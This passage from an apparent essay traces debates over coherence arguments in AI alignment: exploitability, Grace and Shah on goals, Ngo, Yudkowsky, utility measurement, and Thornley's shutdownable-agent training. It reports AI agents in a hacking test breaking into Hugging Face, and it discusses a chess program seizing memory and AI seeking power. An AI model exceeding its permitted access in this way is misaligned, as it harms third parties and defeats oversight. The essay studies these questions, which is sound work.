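The argument for the second claim is that people will work hard to make advanced AI competent. Engineers will improve the most capable systems and abandon the others, and they will use AI to help. Since being exploitable seems to make a system less competent, this work should make AI unexploitable. Bales accepts that the work will reduce exploitability but doubts that it will eliminate it.

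He points out that company boards face fierce competition, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Democracies can have the same problem when one government replaces another. Either the losses from circular preferences are small or these ways of deciding have benefits that make up for them.

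More intelligence might even make consistency harder. Bales cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do. A more intelligent agent notices more differences between situations and can have preferences about all of them, so it may have more preferences to keep consistent. Bales calls these initial arguments "handwavey" and doesn't treat them as decisive.

The benefits of being immune to money pumps may also be small. An exploiter would have to know the AI's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to make the right offers. If the AI had circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, the exploiter would need to have some to trade. An AI that satisfied every axiom could still fall for a fraud, give in to a threat, or lose money to an investor who knew more about the stock market.

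But an AI can lose out without an exploiter, as Wentworth's traveller does. If it kept undoing its own work, it would waste resources even if no one else knew what it wanted. Bales's stronger arguments are therefore about the costs of becoming fully coherent:

- The work could go into something else. Teaching an AI about finance might protect it from more losses than making its preferences consistent would.
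- Exact expected utility takes too much computation if the AI describes the world in detail. An AI that merely behaved as though it had done the calculation would have to solve the same problem in some other way. It could use a coarser description or an approximation, but it would give up some accuracy.
- An AI that designs its own successor may not want the successor to be coherent.

The last of these is a problem for Omohundro's expectation that a self-improving AI would remove its own irrationalities. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If its successor has transitive preferences, it must lack at least one of these preferences. Say it prefers A to C. The successor will then spend resources on getting A instead of C, which the original AI considers worse. The original AI still has some reason to make the repair, since a successor with circular preferences could waste resources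 too, but any repair means giving up something it prefers.

Bales concludes that the disadvantages of complete immunity to exploitation plausibly outweigh the advantages. He thinks development may still push AI towards behaving like an expected-utility maximizer, especially in situations that it is likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. An AI that deals mainly with people might be consistent in most of those dealings but not in every situation.

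### What we would need to know about the utility function

Bales rejects the third claim for Shah's reason, that any behaviour fits some utility function. To predict anything about an AI, we need to know which utility functions it is likely to have. We might learn this by studying current training methods, or argue that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. Both approaches require us to know a good deal about AI already, whereas coherence arguments had seemed to offer predictions without that knowledge.

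Once we know what an AI is likely to want, expected utility theory might not add much. Bales thinks it is still worth using alongside other models, including game theory and informal ideas about goals. He describes such models as "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty".

Chess programs show that predictions about an AI can depend heavily on details its utility function leaves out. In response to Omohundro's example of a chess-playing robot, a commenter on *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* pointed out that chess programs had become superhuman without anyone seeing one shut down other programs on its computer to get more memory.

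Another commenter replied with a way this could happen. A chess program that searches through possible moves may use up the computer's memory, and the operating system may then shut down other programs instead of the chess program to free memory. The chess program can then search further and is more likely to win. If it learns from experience how to direct its search, it might learn to fill the memory early in each game without ever representing that other programs exist.

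The first commenter thought this supported their own view, because the story depends on how the program limits its use of memory and how the operating system responds, so an hour spent reading the source code would be more useful than a theorem about utility maximizers. This seems right for chess. A program that shuts down its neighbours and one that doesn't may both be trying to win, but they differ in what they can affect and what they have learned about the effects.

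### Katja Grace's argument for a pressure towards goals

The weaker version of Bales's second claim is close to what Grace had argued in 2021. She went further and suggested that pressure towards coherence is pressure towards goal-directedness.

Shah showed that a coherent agent could behave in any way at all. Grace replies that coherence can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. She adds that fitting a utility function to an AI's behaviour doesn't show that the AI is coherent, because coherence depends on the AI's actual preferences and beliefs.

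She imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple are happy where they are. The other couple want to go out but can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. We would expect the second car to drive off once the couple settle their argument. Similarly, a robot might twitch because it has conflicting motives. If it can notice the conflict and do something about it, its behaviour will change.

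Another of her examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades the membership to $7 to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. Some utility function fits these choices, since the assistant might like agreeing to things. But suppose it wants its user to have a good membership and to save money, and weighs these aims differently each time it compares them. Then it has a reason to change, and its makers and user have a reason to change it.

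Grace describes three ways incoherence could lead to change. The agent might reform itself, the people or processes that produce it might make it more coherent, or it might lose out to more coherent rivals. She concentrates on the first and guesses at where it would lead.

Grace expects an agent to end up much as it started, only less conflicted. Suppose it would trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. It is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop a wish to ride a dolphin, or a desire for the exact sequence of trades it happened to make. With a fixed rate, it will waste fewer balls and so pursue the same aims more effectively. Similarly, a company that rotates between three chief executives with different priorities is wasteful because each undoes the last one's work. Real AI systems will probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money,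 points or clicks, so Grace thinks few would reform themselves into anything like Shah's twitching robot.

Some odd preferences would survive this process. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days isn't inconsistent, and has no reason of its own to change. But its owner would have a reason to change it if they refused to buy a red ball for $13 and then found that the agent had paid $15 for one because it was Tuesday.

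Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because we don't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. It hasn't stopped people from making the usual Allais choices, even after hundreds of thousands of years, although she notes that computers have sometimes done quickly what took evolution and culture that long. She also isn't sure that an incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to become coherent. Bales's example of the AI and its successor suggests one reason it might not.

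### The replies from Shah and Ngo

In the comments under Grace's post, Shah said that she had misunderstood his target, which was only the inference from intelligence to having goals.

Grace answered by distinguishing two senses of having goals. An agent weakly has goals if it has some drive towards something, at least sometimes, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. She had taken coherence arguments to be about how an agent gets from weak goals to strong ones, while Shah was questioning how it gets from intelligence to weak goals. Shah agreed with this description. He thought her argument made sense for the step from weak goals to strong ones, though he didn't know how large the effect would be, but he thought intelligence gave relatively little reason to expect even weak goals. As an example, he said it was questionable at best whether GPT-3, a language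 model released in 2020, cared about anything. Grace then summarized the debate on a page for AI Impacts, and Shah approved the summary.

They also agreed that the pressure probably doesn't exist for a system with no goals at all. This makes Grace's argument less useful as a forecast, because someone must first show that an AI has weak goals. The argument is more useful for an AI with many half-formed and conflicting aims, since it suggests that the AI might become more single-minded.

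Ngo had a different objection to Grace's claim about becoming an expected-utility maximizer. He didn't know what it meant and doubted that anyone did, though he didn't think it was false. Grace had said that coherence depends on an agent's internal preferences, but she suggested defining a preference as a tendency to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. This defines preferences by behaviour again, so Ngo thought Shah's original criticism still applied.

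He compared utility to the health points of computer game characters. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die if they suffer too much damage, but it would be a mistake to conclude that they have health points, or to use the concept in place of health.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, liked the analogy but drew a different lesson from it. He said to suppose someone proved that the best way for doctors to decide which patients to treat first involved giving each patient a number of health points, and that similar injuries take away similar numbers of points from different people. He thought this would be a big advance even if the proof relied on an intuitive idea of damage. Ngo agreed that it could help doctors set priorities, but said that a doctor designing an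 artificial liver would be wrong to try to maximize its health points, because the concept doesn't apply to cells and tissues. Ngo thinks people make a similar mistake when they use utilities to reason about how to design AI.

Ngo's criticism does more damage to the claim that an AI will become an expected-utility maximizer in an exact sense than to the rougher claim that conflicts within an AI tend to get resolved. We don't need a theory of preferences, or utilities for the sea and the mountain, to see that the couple in the car disagree. With an AI, however, somebody would have to work out which of its internal features correspond to the two people.

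### Training as the missing premise

An AI's first goals could well come from its training. Yudkowsky made an argument of this kind in a comment under Shah's post. He wrote it after a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Yudkowsky argues from reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for doing well at a task. If training grades later outcomes, an AI that trades in circles will score worse than one that keeps its money. Training will therefore tend to remove circular trading, along with any preference for histories full of it. He thinks evolution did the same to animals, which mostly behave as though they had ranked desires. He explains the success of the attack on Hugging Face the same way, arguing that agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would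 have been too incoherent to carry it out.

Another commenter replied that the full argument has two parts. The first is that outcomes matter to the agent, which needs its own justification. The second is that a highly competent agent will seek resources and power if outcomes matter to it. In the commenter's view, Shah had pointed out only that the argument needs the first part, and Yudkowsky had now supplied it with a claim about how people train AI.

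The same commenter considered this a perfectly good way to fill it in. They strongly expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, and thought that competition between developers or carelessness could also produce such AI. But they didn't think anyone had proved that powerful AI would be like this, and they thought the remaining uncertainty mattered for people trying to make AI safe.

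Some of the later disagreement was about whether the term "coherence argument" covers Yudkowsky's point. One person said that it does, along with a wide range of other arguments, and that critics kept defining the term narrowly to make it easier to attack. The commenter who had divided the argument in two replied that people had always used the term for claims about how effective agents behave, not for predictions about what AI developers will do.

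They also gave an example without the first part, in which bored teenagers play a stock-market game in class. The teenagers don't care about finishing with a lot of pretend money, but they all enjoy making the prices match their favourite funny numbers. Anyone who wanted the money could make an easy profit, but nobody wants it, so the prices stay inconsistent. Someone objected that these teenagers would soon run out of money, leaving the market to players who traded more coherently. This is Grace's pressure from competition, and it would work if at least a few players wanted to make a profit, but otherwise there would be no one to take over the market.

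Yudkowsky's premise is much easier to defend for current AI than a premise about intelligence alone. Shah had already moved in this direction before the exchange. He wrote that he had once expected reinforcement learning with large neural networks not to lead to highly capable general AI, but now thought it more likely to. This made him think powerful AI was more likely to be goal-directed, though he still didn't consider it clear that such training produces goals.

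Training can also grade actions as well as outcomes. Developers could reward a trading program for its profits and penalize it for breaking the law to get them. If the program learned preferences about both its actions and their results, it might turn down a profitable but illegal trade without being incoherent. Training removes circular behaviour only where it lowers the score, so it could leave other preferences over histories in place.

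The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that AI agents can work towards a result over many steps, but we can see this from what they did, without a coherence argument. We can't tell from the attack whether the agents' preferences satisfied the axioms, because agents with a few preferential gaps could presumably have done the same thing.

### Measuring what an AI prefers

Another approach is to look for preferences in existing AI systems, as Mazeika and colleagues did with language models in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had the models choose between pairs of possible outcomes described in words, then fitted a utility to each outcome. More capable models chose more consistently, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices better.

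Shah's construction doesn't make this result trivial. Each outcome appears in many pairs, so the same utility for it has to fit many choices. If a model's preferences were circular, no set of utilities would fit them well.

However, a good fit can hide a gap. The method allows for answers that vary by giving each outcome a range of utilities in the shape of a bell curve, with an average and a spread. Suppose a model has Ann's preferences. It always chooses the egg with a dollar over the egg alone, and picks at random between the album and either of them. These utilities fit its choices almost perfectly:

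| Outcome | Average utility | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 0 | 0.1 |
| Egg and $1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Album | 0.5 | 10 |

They predict that the model will choose the album over the egg 52% of the time, the album over the egg with the dollar 48% of the time, and the egg with the dollar over the egg alone almost always. The only sign of the gap is the album's unusually large spread. If the model were indifferent between the egg and the album, the album would have a small spread and an average close to 0, and the model would almost always choose the egg with the dollar over the album.

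Forced choices can therefore help researchers tell a gap from indifference if they include slightly improved versions of the outcomes and ask each question many times, since a single answer can't separate the two. Even with many answers, a large spread might instead mean that the model's liking for the album changes from moment to moment.

A language model may also favour whichever option comes first. Researchers can ask each question in both orders and average the answers. But a model that always answered "A" would then appear indifferent between all outcomes, and a utility function that gave every outcome the same value would fit it. Such a model would be much like Shah's agent that always takes the action whose name starts with A.

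A good fit also doesn't show that a model will act on the preferences it reports. It might rank outcomes consistently because it has learned how people talk about them, yet have no tendency to bring about the ones it ranks highest. To find out, researchers would have to let it act in a variety of situations and see whether it kept working towards the same outcomes when this became difficult.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024), Thornley and several co-authors deliberately tried to create a gap. They trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid, where an agent could delay its own shutdown by pressing a button. They wanted the agents to collect coins effectively however long they had, but to have no preference between a short run and a long one, so they reduced an agent's reward if it kept choosing runs of the same length.

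In a simplified version, an agent plays twice and can't remember the first run when it plays the second. Each time, it chooses a short or long run and earns 1 for collecting all the coins it can in a run of that length. The second run earns only 0.9 if it is the same length as the first. An agent that always chooses a short run earns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. One that chooses between the two lengths at random, with equal probability, repeats its first choice half the time, so it earns 1.95 on average, the highest average possible. In the experiments, the agents learned to choose fairly randomly between lengths and to collect coins effectively at both.

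An agent that chooses at random might simply be indifferent. But the reward depends on the share of the available coins the agent collects, so it doesn't go up if the researchers make the coins in the longer run more valuable. An agent that has fully learned this will keep choosing at random, even though it prefers more valuable coins to less valuable ones within a run of a given length. This pattern is a preferential gap, and researchers can test for it by changing the value of the coins and checking whether the agent still chooses at random.

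The ideal agent in this training also maximizes its expected reward over the whole series of runs. An observer could therefore represent its behaviour as expected-utility maximization by treating each series as a single outcome, even though the agent has a gap between a short run and a long one. The agent is modestly goal-directed, since it heads for the coins wherever they are. Experiments with agents on a small grid don't show that the same training would work on an AI that can make plans in the real world.

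## Who made each point first, and how it spread

Decision theorists had published both criticisms before anyone applied coherence arguments to AI. Aumann questioned completeness in 1962, and Broome and Dreier asked in the 1990s whether any choice could violate the axioms if we describe outcomes finely enough. Omohundro's first paper on self-improving AI appeared in 2007. Alignment researchers seem to have rediscovered most of the same problems independently, and the clearest exchanges between the two groups date from 2023.

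Citations, acknowledgments, and people's own accounts of what they had read are better evidence of who learned what from whom than the order of publication.

### Utility functions that fit any behaviour

Decision theorists raised this point as a threat to decision theory itself. Broome argued in 1991 that describing options finely enough could make any circular preferences transitive, unless something limited the descriptions. Sen argued in 1993 that we can't judge whether choices are consistent by looking only at the choices. Dreier came closest to Shah's version in 1996, when he wrote that nobody could reveal circular preferences through behaviour.

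In AI, the point first came up as a technical problem in inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. This is weaker than Shah's claim, because a zero reward fits the agent's behaviour only by rating all behaviour equally. Russell later founded the centre in Berkeley where Shah wrote his post.

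Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) came much closer. Dewey observed that we can describe any agent as maximizing a utility function over its history of observations and actions. He saw this as an advantage because he wanted a general way to describe agents. Shah cites the paper in his post for a different point, about AI systems that tamper with their own rewards, but it may be one of the places where Shah thought he had seen the construction before.

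The idea was also familiar on LessWrong. In what seems to be an early discussion there, one member remarked in passing that "expected utility optimization can mimic any behavior", but wanted to represent people's preferences instead of mimicking what they do. The member described actual human preferences as incomplete and circular, and doubted that there was a single right way to turn them into a utility function. Someone replied that a utility function could represent even incomplete and circular preferences, since it could contain a detailed scan of the person.

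The paper Shah credits with the construction appears to be *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which Jan Leike, David Krueger and colleagues published in 2018, shortly before his post. By then the construction was at least seven years old in AI. Shah's contribution was to use it to argue that goals can't be inferred from intelligence, whereas earlier writers had used it for other purposes.

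### What Shah owed to Dreier

A later comment under Shah's post, apparently by Shah himself, recommends Dreier's *Rational preference*. The commenter had "finally read" the paper and thought it "basically has all of the technical content of this post". He called it a more in-depth version of the post and thanked whoever had told him about it, though he couldn't remember who. The comment follows one of Shah's that mentions a critical review of the post, which suggests that he wrote it at least a year or so after the post.

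If the commenter is Shah, "finally read" implies that he hadn't read Dreier's paper when he wrote the post. The post credits an AI paper for the construction and doesn't mention Dreier. This is good evidence that Shah didn't take the argument from Dreier. The idea could still have passed from decision theory into AI before it reached him, but neither the post nor the comment contains evidence of this. Whoever recommended the paper evidently knew enough about both subjects to see the connection.

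The commenter was right about most of the technical content. He equated Dreier's fine-grained descriptions with Shah's move from world states to histories, and noticed that both use a similar construction to show that behaviour can't reveal circular preferences. But he was less fair to Dreier's attempt to save the theory. He summarized it as asking people whether they had really distinguished their options so finely, and took this as a partial admission that behaviour can't reveal inconsistency. The summary, which he conceded was somewhat inaccurate, leaves out Dreier's argument that transitivity also applies to preferences between things that nobody could offer as a pair.

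Dreier's abstract helps explain why AI researchers might have missed the paper. Dreier writes that decision theory could be used to predict the behaviour of corporations or the stock market, in which case "utility" might mean money profit and the theory would be empirical. Dreier then turns to decision theory as an account of practical rationality. The paper appeared in *Theory and Decision*, and a philosophy database lists 41 works that cite it. The ones displayed are by philosophers writing about belief, religious faith and attitudes to risk. The database would probably miss most forum posts, so it can't show that nobody in AI had read the paper.

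The use that Dreier set aside is closer to what writers on AI needed. If we decide in advance that a company's utility is its profit, we can no longer explain its behaviour by inventing a preference for whatever it did. Alignment researchers later reached the same conclusion about AI, that we can't predict anything from expected utility theory unless we know something about the utility function.

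### Doubts about completeness before 2023

Economists had given several reasons to doubt completeness by the time Omohundro wrote. Thornley posted his essay on LessWrong under the name EJT, and a reader quoted some of those reasons in the comments. One quoted passage lists Aumann, Bewley (1986) and Mandler (1999) among the strong defenders of the view that completeness, unlike transitivity, may not be a basic requirement of rationality.

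According to the same passage, some decision-makers are groups of people with different objectives. When economists study bargaining between coalitions, they may give each member a separate utility function and treat the coalition's preferences as incomplete. Wentworth's committee of utility maximizers is very similar, but he described it in 2019 while trying to understand financial markets, and the similarity alone doesn't show that he borrowed the idea.

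LessWrong members were already arguing about completeness in April 2009. In *How Not to be Stupid*, Psy-Kosh (2009) tried to derive decision theory step by step from the principle that you shouldn't needlessly lose. Psy-Kosh argued that readers were confused if they thought they could neither prefer one of two situations nor rank them equally. If they would choose A when pressed, they had ranked A higher. If they would rather let a coin decide, they were at least close enough to indifferent. Psy-Kosh called this the weakest point in the argument so far, but said it didn't seem all that weak.

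The original post also claimed to show that people with incomplete preferences would lose out. The replies suggest that the argument concerned someone who has A₁ and can trade it for B₂, then trade B₂ for A₃. She prefers A₃ to A₁ but can't compare either with B₂. If she turns down the first trade because she doesn't prefer B₂ to A₁, she never gets A₃.

Readers objected that this depends on what she knows. If she knows about both exchanges, she knows she can get from A₁ to A₃, and will do so. The stop at B₂ is "just an implementation detail". If she doesn't know about the second exchange, her problem is ignorance, and there is "nothing irrational about sometimes reaching suboptimal decisions" without all the relevant information. Another reader supposed that A₁ is ten dollars, B₂ is horrible torture and A₃ is twenty dollars. He would make both exchanges at once and avoid the torture, but this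 wouldn't show that torture is better than ten dollars.

On 29 April, Psy-Kosh edited the post to withdraw the claim to have shown that incomparable situations lead to losses, and removed the argument. In the comments on the next post in the series, Psy-Kosh asked a critic to accept a weaker claim, that if an agent always either prefers one of two situations or is indifferent between them, it can avoid needless losses only if its preferences aren't circular. The critic accepted this for idealized agents but wasn't yet convinced about humans.

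Thornley gave much the same two answers in 2023. His essay doesn't cite the 2009 discussion, so he probably reached them independently. One 2009 reader had raised the separate problem that real numbers might not be able to represent a complete ranking, as with the bodyguard who won't trade any risk to his client's life for money.

Wentworth's 2019 post went further than the 2009 discussion by giving an agent with incomplete preferences a policy for avoiding exploitation, which was to accept only trades it prefers. In a footnote, Thornley points out that this isn't enough. Suppose Ann can exchange the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg and a dollar. Under Wentworth's policy, she will refuse the first trade and end up with only the egg. Thornley was looking for a policy that would protect an agent against trades that leave it worse off, as Wentworth's did, and also let it reach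 an improvement, as the readers in 2009 had explained it could.

### Whether Thornley's objection was new

Thornley wrote that people had challenged coherence arguments in many ways, but that nobody seemed to have pointed out that the theorems the arguments rely on don't exist. He supported this with quotations from fourteen papers, posts and talks, beginning with Omohundro's 2007 paper.

Shah disagreed. He thought Thornley's doubts about completeness were basically the same as an objection he himself had made in 2018, in the part of his post headed "There are no coherence arguments that say you must have preferences". He hadn't connected it to the completeness axiom because he thought it was a mistake to get bogged down in the assumptions of particular theorems when he could make the same point in ordinary English.

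Thornley replied that he was correcting a mistake about the theorems, and that he hadn't seen anyone point out that the theorems don't show what people had claimed. He granted that someone could work this out from things already known, but he thought the error was worth correcting directly because people could easily miss that reasoning.

Shah's 2018 post says that the von Neumann and Morgenstern theorem describes how to behave if you have "a complete and consistent preference ordering over outcomes", so Shah had noticed that completeness was an assumption. But Shah did not use it to question the claim, made at the start of the post, that anyone who departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy. Thornley quotes that claim as an example of the error.

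The two objections also differ in substance. Shah asked why an AI should have preferences at all, giving the example of a robot that twitches, whereas Thornley asked why an AI with preferences should be able to rank every pair of options, as completeness requires. A counterexample to completeness needs someone who can't rank some pair of options, even as equal, like Ann. The robot doesn't qualify, because we could represent it as indifferent between everything, which is a complete set of preferences. Thornley told Yudkowsky that we could represent a rock the same way.

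At least one alignment researcher had doubted completeness before Thornley, but he may well have been the first to check the cited theorems one by one and report that none of them supports the claim. Nobody in the discussion seems to have given an earlier example. His policy for avoiding money pumps improves on Wentworth's, though the decision theorist Gustafsson had already considered something similar, which he called the Conservative Approach.

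One exchange under the essay suggests how people had forgotten older objections. A critic asked Thornley for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences, and another reader linked to two old forum comments. The critic thought both were great, and discovered that he had strongly upvoted them when they first appeared.

### How the two groups came into contact

Thornley, a philosopher, wrote his essay during a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety. He thanks Bales, the other fellows and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, for their comments. When he emailed Bales to ask for comments, Bales replied with a draft of his own paper on coherence arguments, so each had written a draft before seeing the other's. In his published paper, Bales thanks Thornley and cites his essay on whether results about rationality carry over to predictions about AI.

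Bales was then at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford where Thornley also worked. He thanks Hilary Greaves, the philosopher who had been the institute's first director, among others. By then a philosopher could draw extensively on the alignment literature, and Bales cites eight posts or comments on internet forums, by Shah, Ngo, Grace, Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and others, and two pages from Arbital.

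The same list includes Broome's paper on moderate Humeans and Gustafsson's book. Bales's paper thus connects Shah's argument to the philosophical literature on how to describe outcomes. The connection is only partial, since he doesn't cite Dreier, Aumann, or Wentworth's posts on incomplete preferences.

Bales's paper appeared in a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which Hendrycks co-edited. His centre was therefore involved in both Thornley's essay and the publication of the paper. The issue's other editor announced the paper on LessWrong in *Linkpost: Will AI avoid exploitation?*, noting that members had often discussed its subject there.

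One reader of the announcement suggested an argument he wished Bales had considered. If you can't exploit an AI, modeling it as maximizing utility may be useful to you, even if someone cleverer could exploit it. A poor chess player may have no better way to predict a good player's moves than to expect strong ones. The reader admitted that this is a little circular, because we need a measure of success before we can say that the AI avoids exploitation. We have one for chess, but with an unfamiliar AI we would first have to find out what it is trying to do.

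*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* came out of the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program in the summer of 2023. In it, Petersen set out to defend Thornley's shutdown proposal against Wentworth and Lorell, and thanks both Thornley and Wentworth for discussing the essay and commenting on drafts.

The methods came from decision theory. Besides adapting Bradley's rule, Petersen uses a formal account of decision trees from Peter Hammond and a method for handling ties from Wlodek Rabinowicz. An agent that works backwards from its last choice gets stuck if it has no preference between its final options, because it can't predict which one it will choose. Rabinowicz's method splits the problem into cases, one for each option the agent might choose, solves each case, and then compares the solutions.

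Petersen also noticed that the two groups had been discussing the same idea under different names. Decision theorists call an agent "resolute" if it carries out its original plan whatever it later prefers. The philosopher Edward McClennen introduced the term in 1990. Alignment researchers often discuss an informal version of the idea, which they call "updatelessness".

### Insiders and outsiders

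Thornley distinguishes between authors inside and outside the AI safety community. The questions they ask divide fairly well along this line, but some of the people are harder to classify. Thornley is a philosopher whose essay came out of an AI safety fellowship. In 2014, Bales defended incomplete preferences with Cohen and Handfield in a paper unrelated to AI. In 2023, he suspected that the money pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model an AI's behaviour. He has also written a chapter on AI risk with Ngo, one of the alignment researchers who criticized coherence arguments.

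Omohundro doesn't fit the distinction neatly either. He took his argument from economics but overlooked the completeness axiom. Decision theorists usually state the axioms separately and argue about each one, which makes such an omission easier to see.

Yudkowsky encouraged readers to look at the theorems together, comparing them to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". If many independent theorems support the same conclusion, a doubtful assumption in one of them hardly matters. But the number of theorems is much less reassuring if those about preferences all assume completeness and the others concern only beliefs.

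Alignment researchers had reason to ask what AI will actually do, a question decision theorists could usually ignore. Gustafsson's Decision-Tree Separability is a principle about which choices are rational. Thornley points out that predicting AI behavior requires a different premise, that an advanced AI's choices *won't in fact* depend on options it has already passed up. That premise is false if even one advanced AI chooses differently because of an option it turned down.

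Alignment researchers also asked where preferences come from and whether they will last. Wentworth and Lorell asked whether an agent with gaps in its preferences would have an incentive to fill them in. Thornley saw gaps as something engineers might create on purpose. Decision theorists had mainly asked whether a person with gaps is making a mistake, which they could answer without knowing how the gaps arose.

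### How long the corrections took

Shah published his objection eleven years after Omohundro's first paper, but about a year after Yudkowsky's essay. The objection was slower to gain acceptance. A year after publishing it, Shah wrote that he had expected the point to be obvious once someone made it, but added, "I do not think the community actually believes it yet". Daniel Filan, a colleague at the same Berkeley centre, recommended the post for a collection of the forum's best writing from 2018, partly because he hoped this would provoke people who worried about goal-directed AI into giving better arguments. In 2026, Yudkowsky was still asking whether he had missed something or whether the argument was as bad as it looked, because people had started discussing it again on Twitter.

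Psy-Kosh conceded the completeness objection in 2009, less than two years after Omohundro's paper and almost fourteen years before Thornley's essay. Yet many of the claims that Thornley collected are from after that concession. It is unclear whether the later writers had seen the 2009 discussion. They could easily have missed it, since Psy-Kosh recorded the correction in a note at the end of an introductory post and deleted the argument it referred to.

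Thornley's essay had an effect much sooner. Within a year, Bales had cited it in a philosophy journal and Petersen had proved theorems about agents of the kind it describes. The essay was easier to find than an old comment, and its title was more provocative. It also helped that Thornley had shown a draft to people who knew both literatures.
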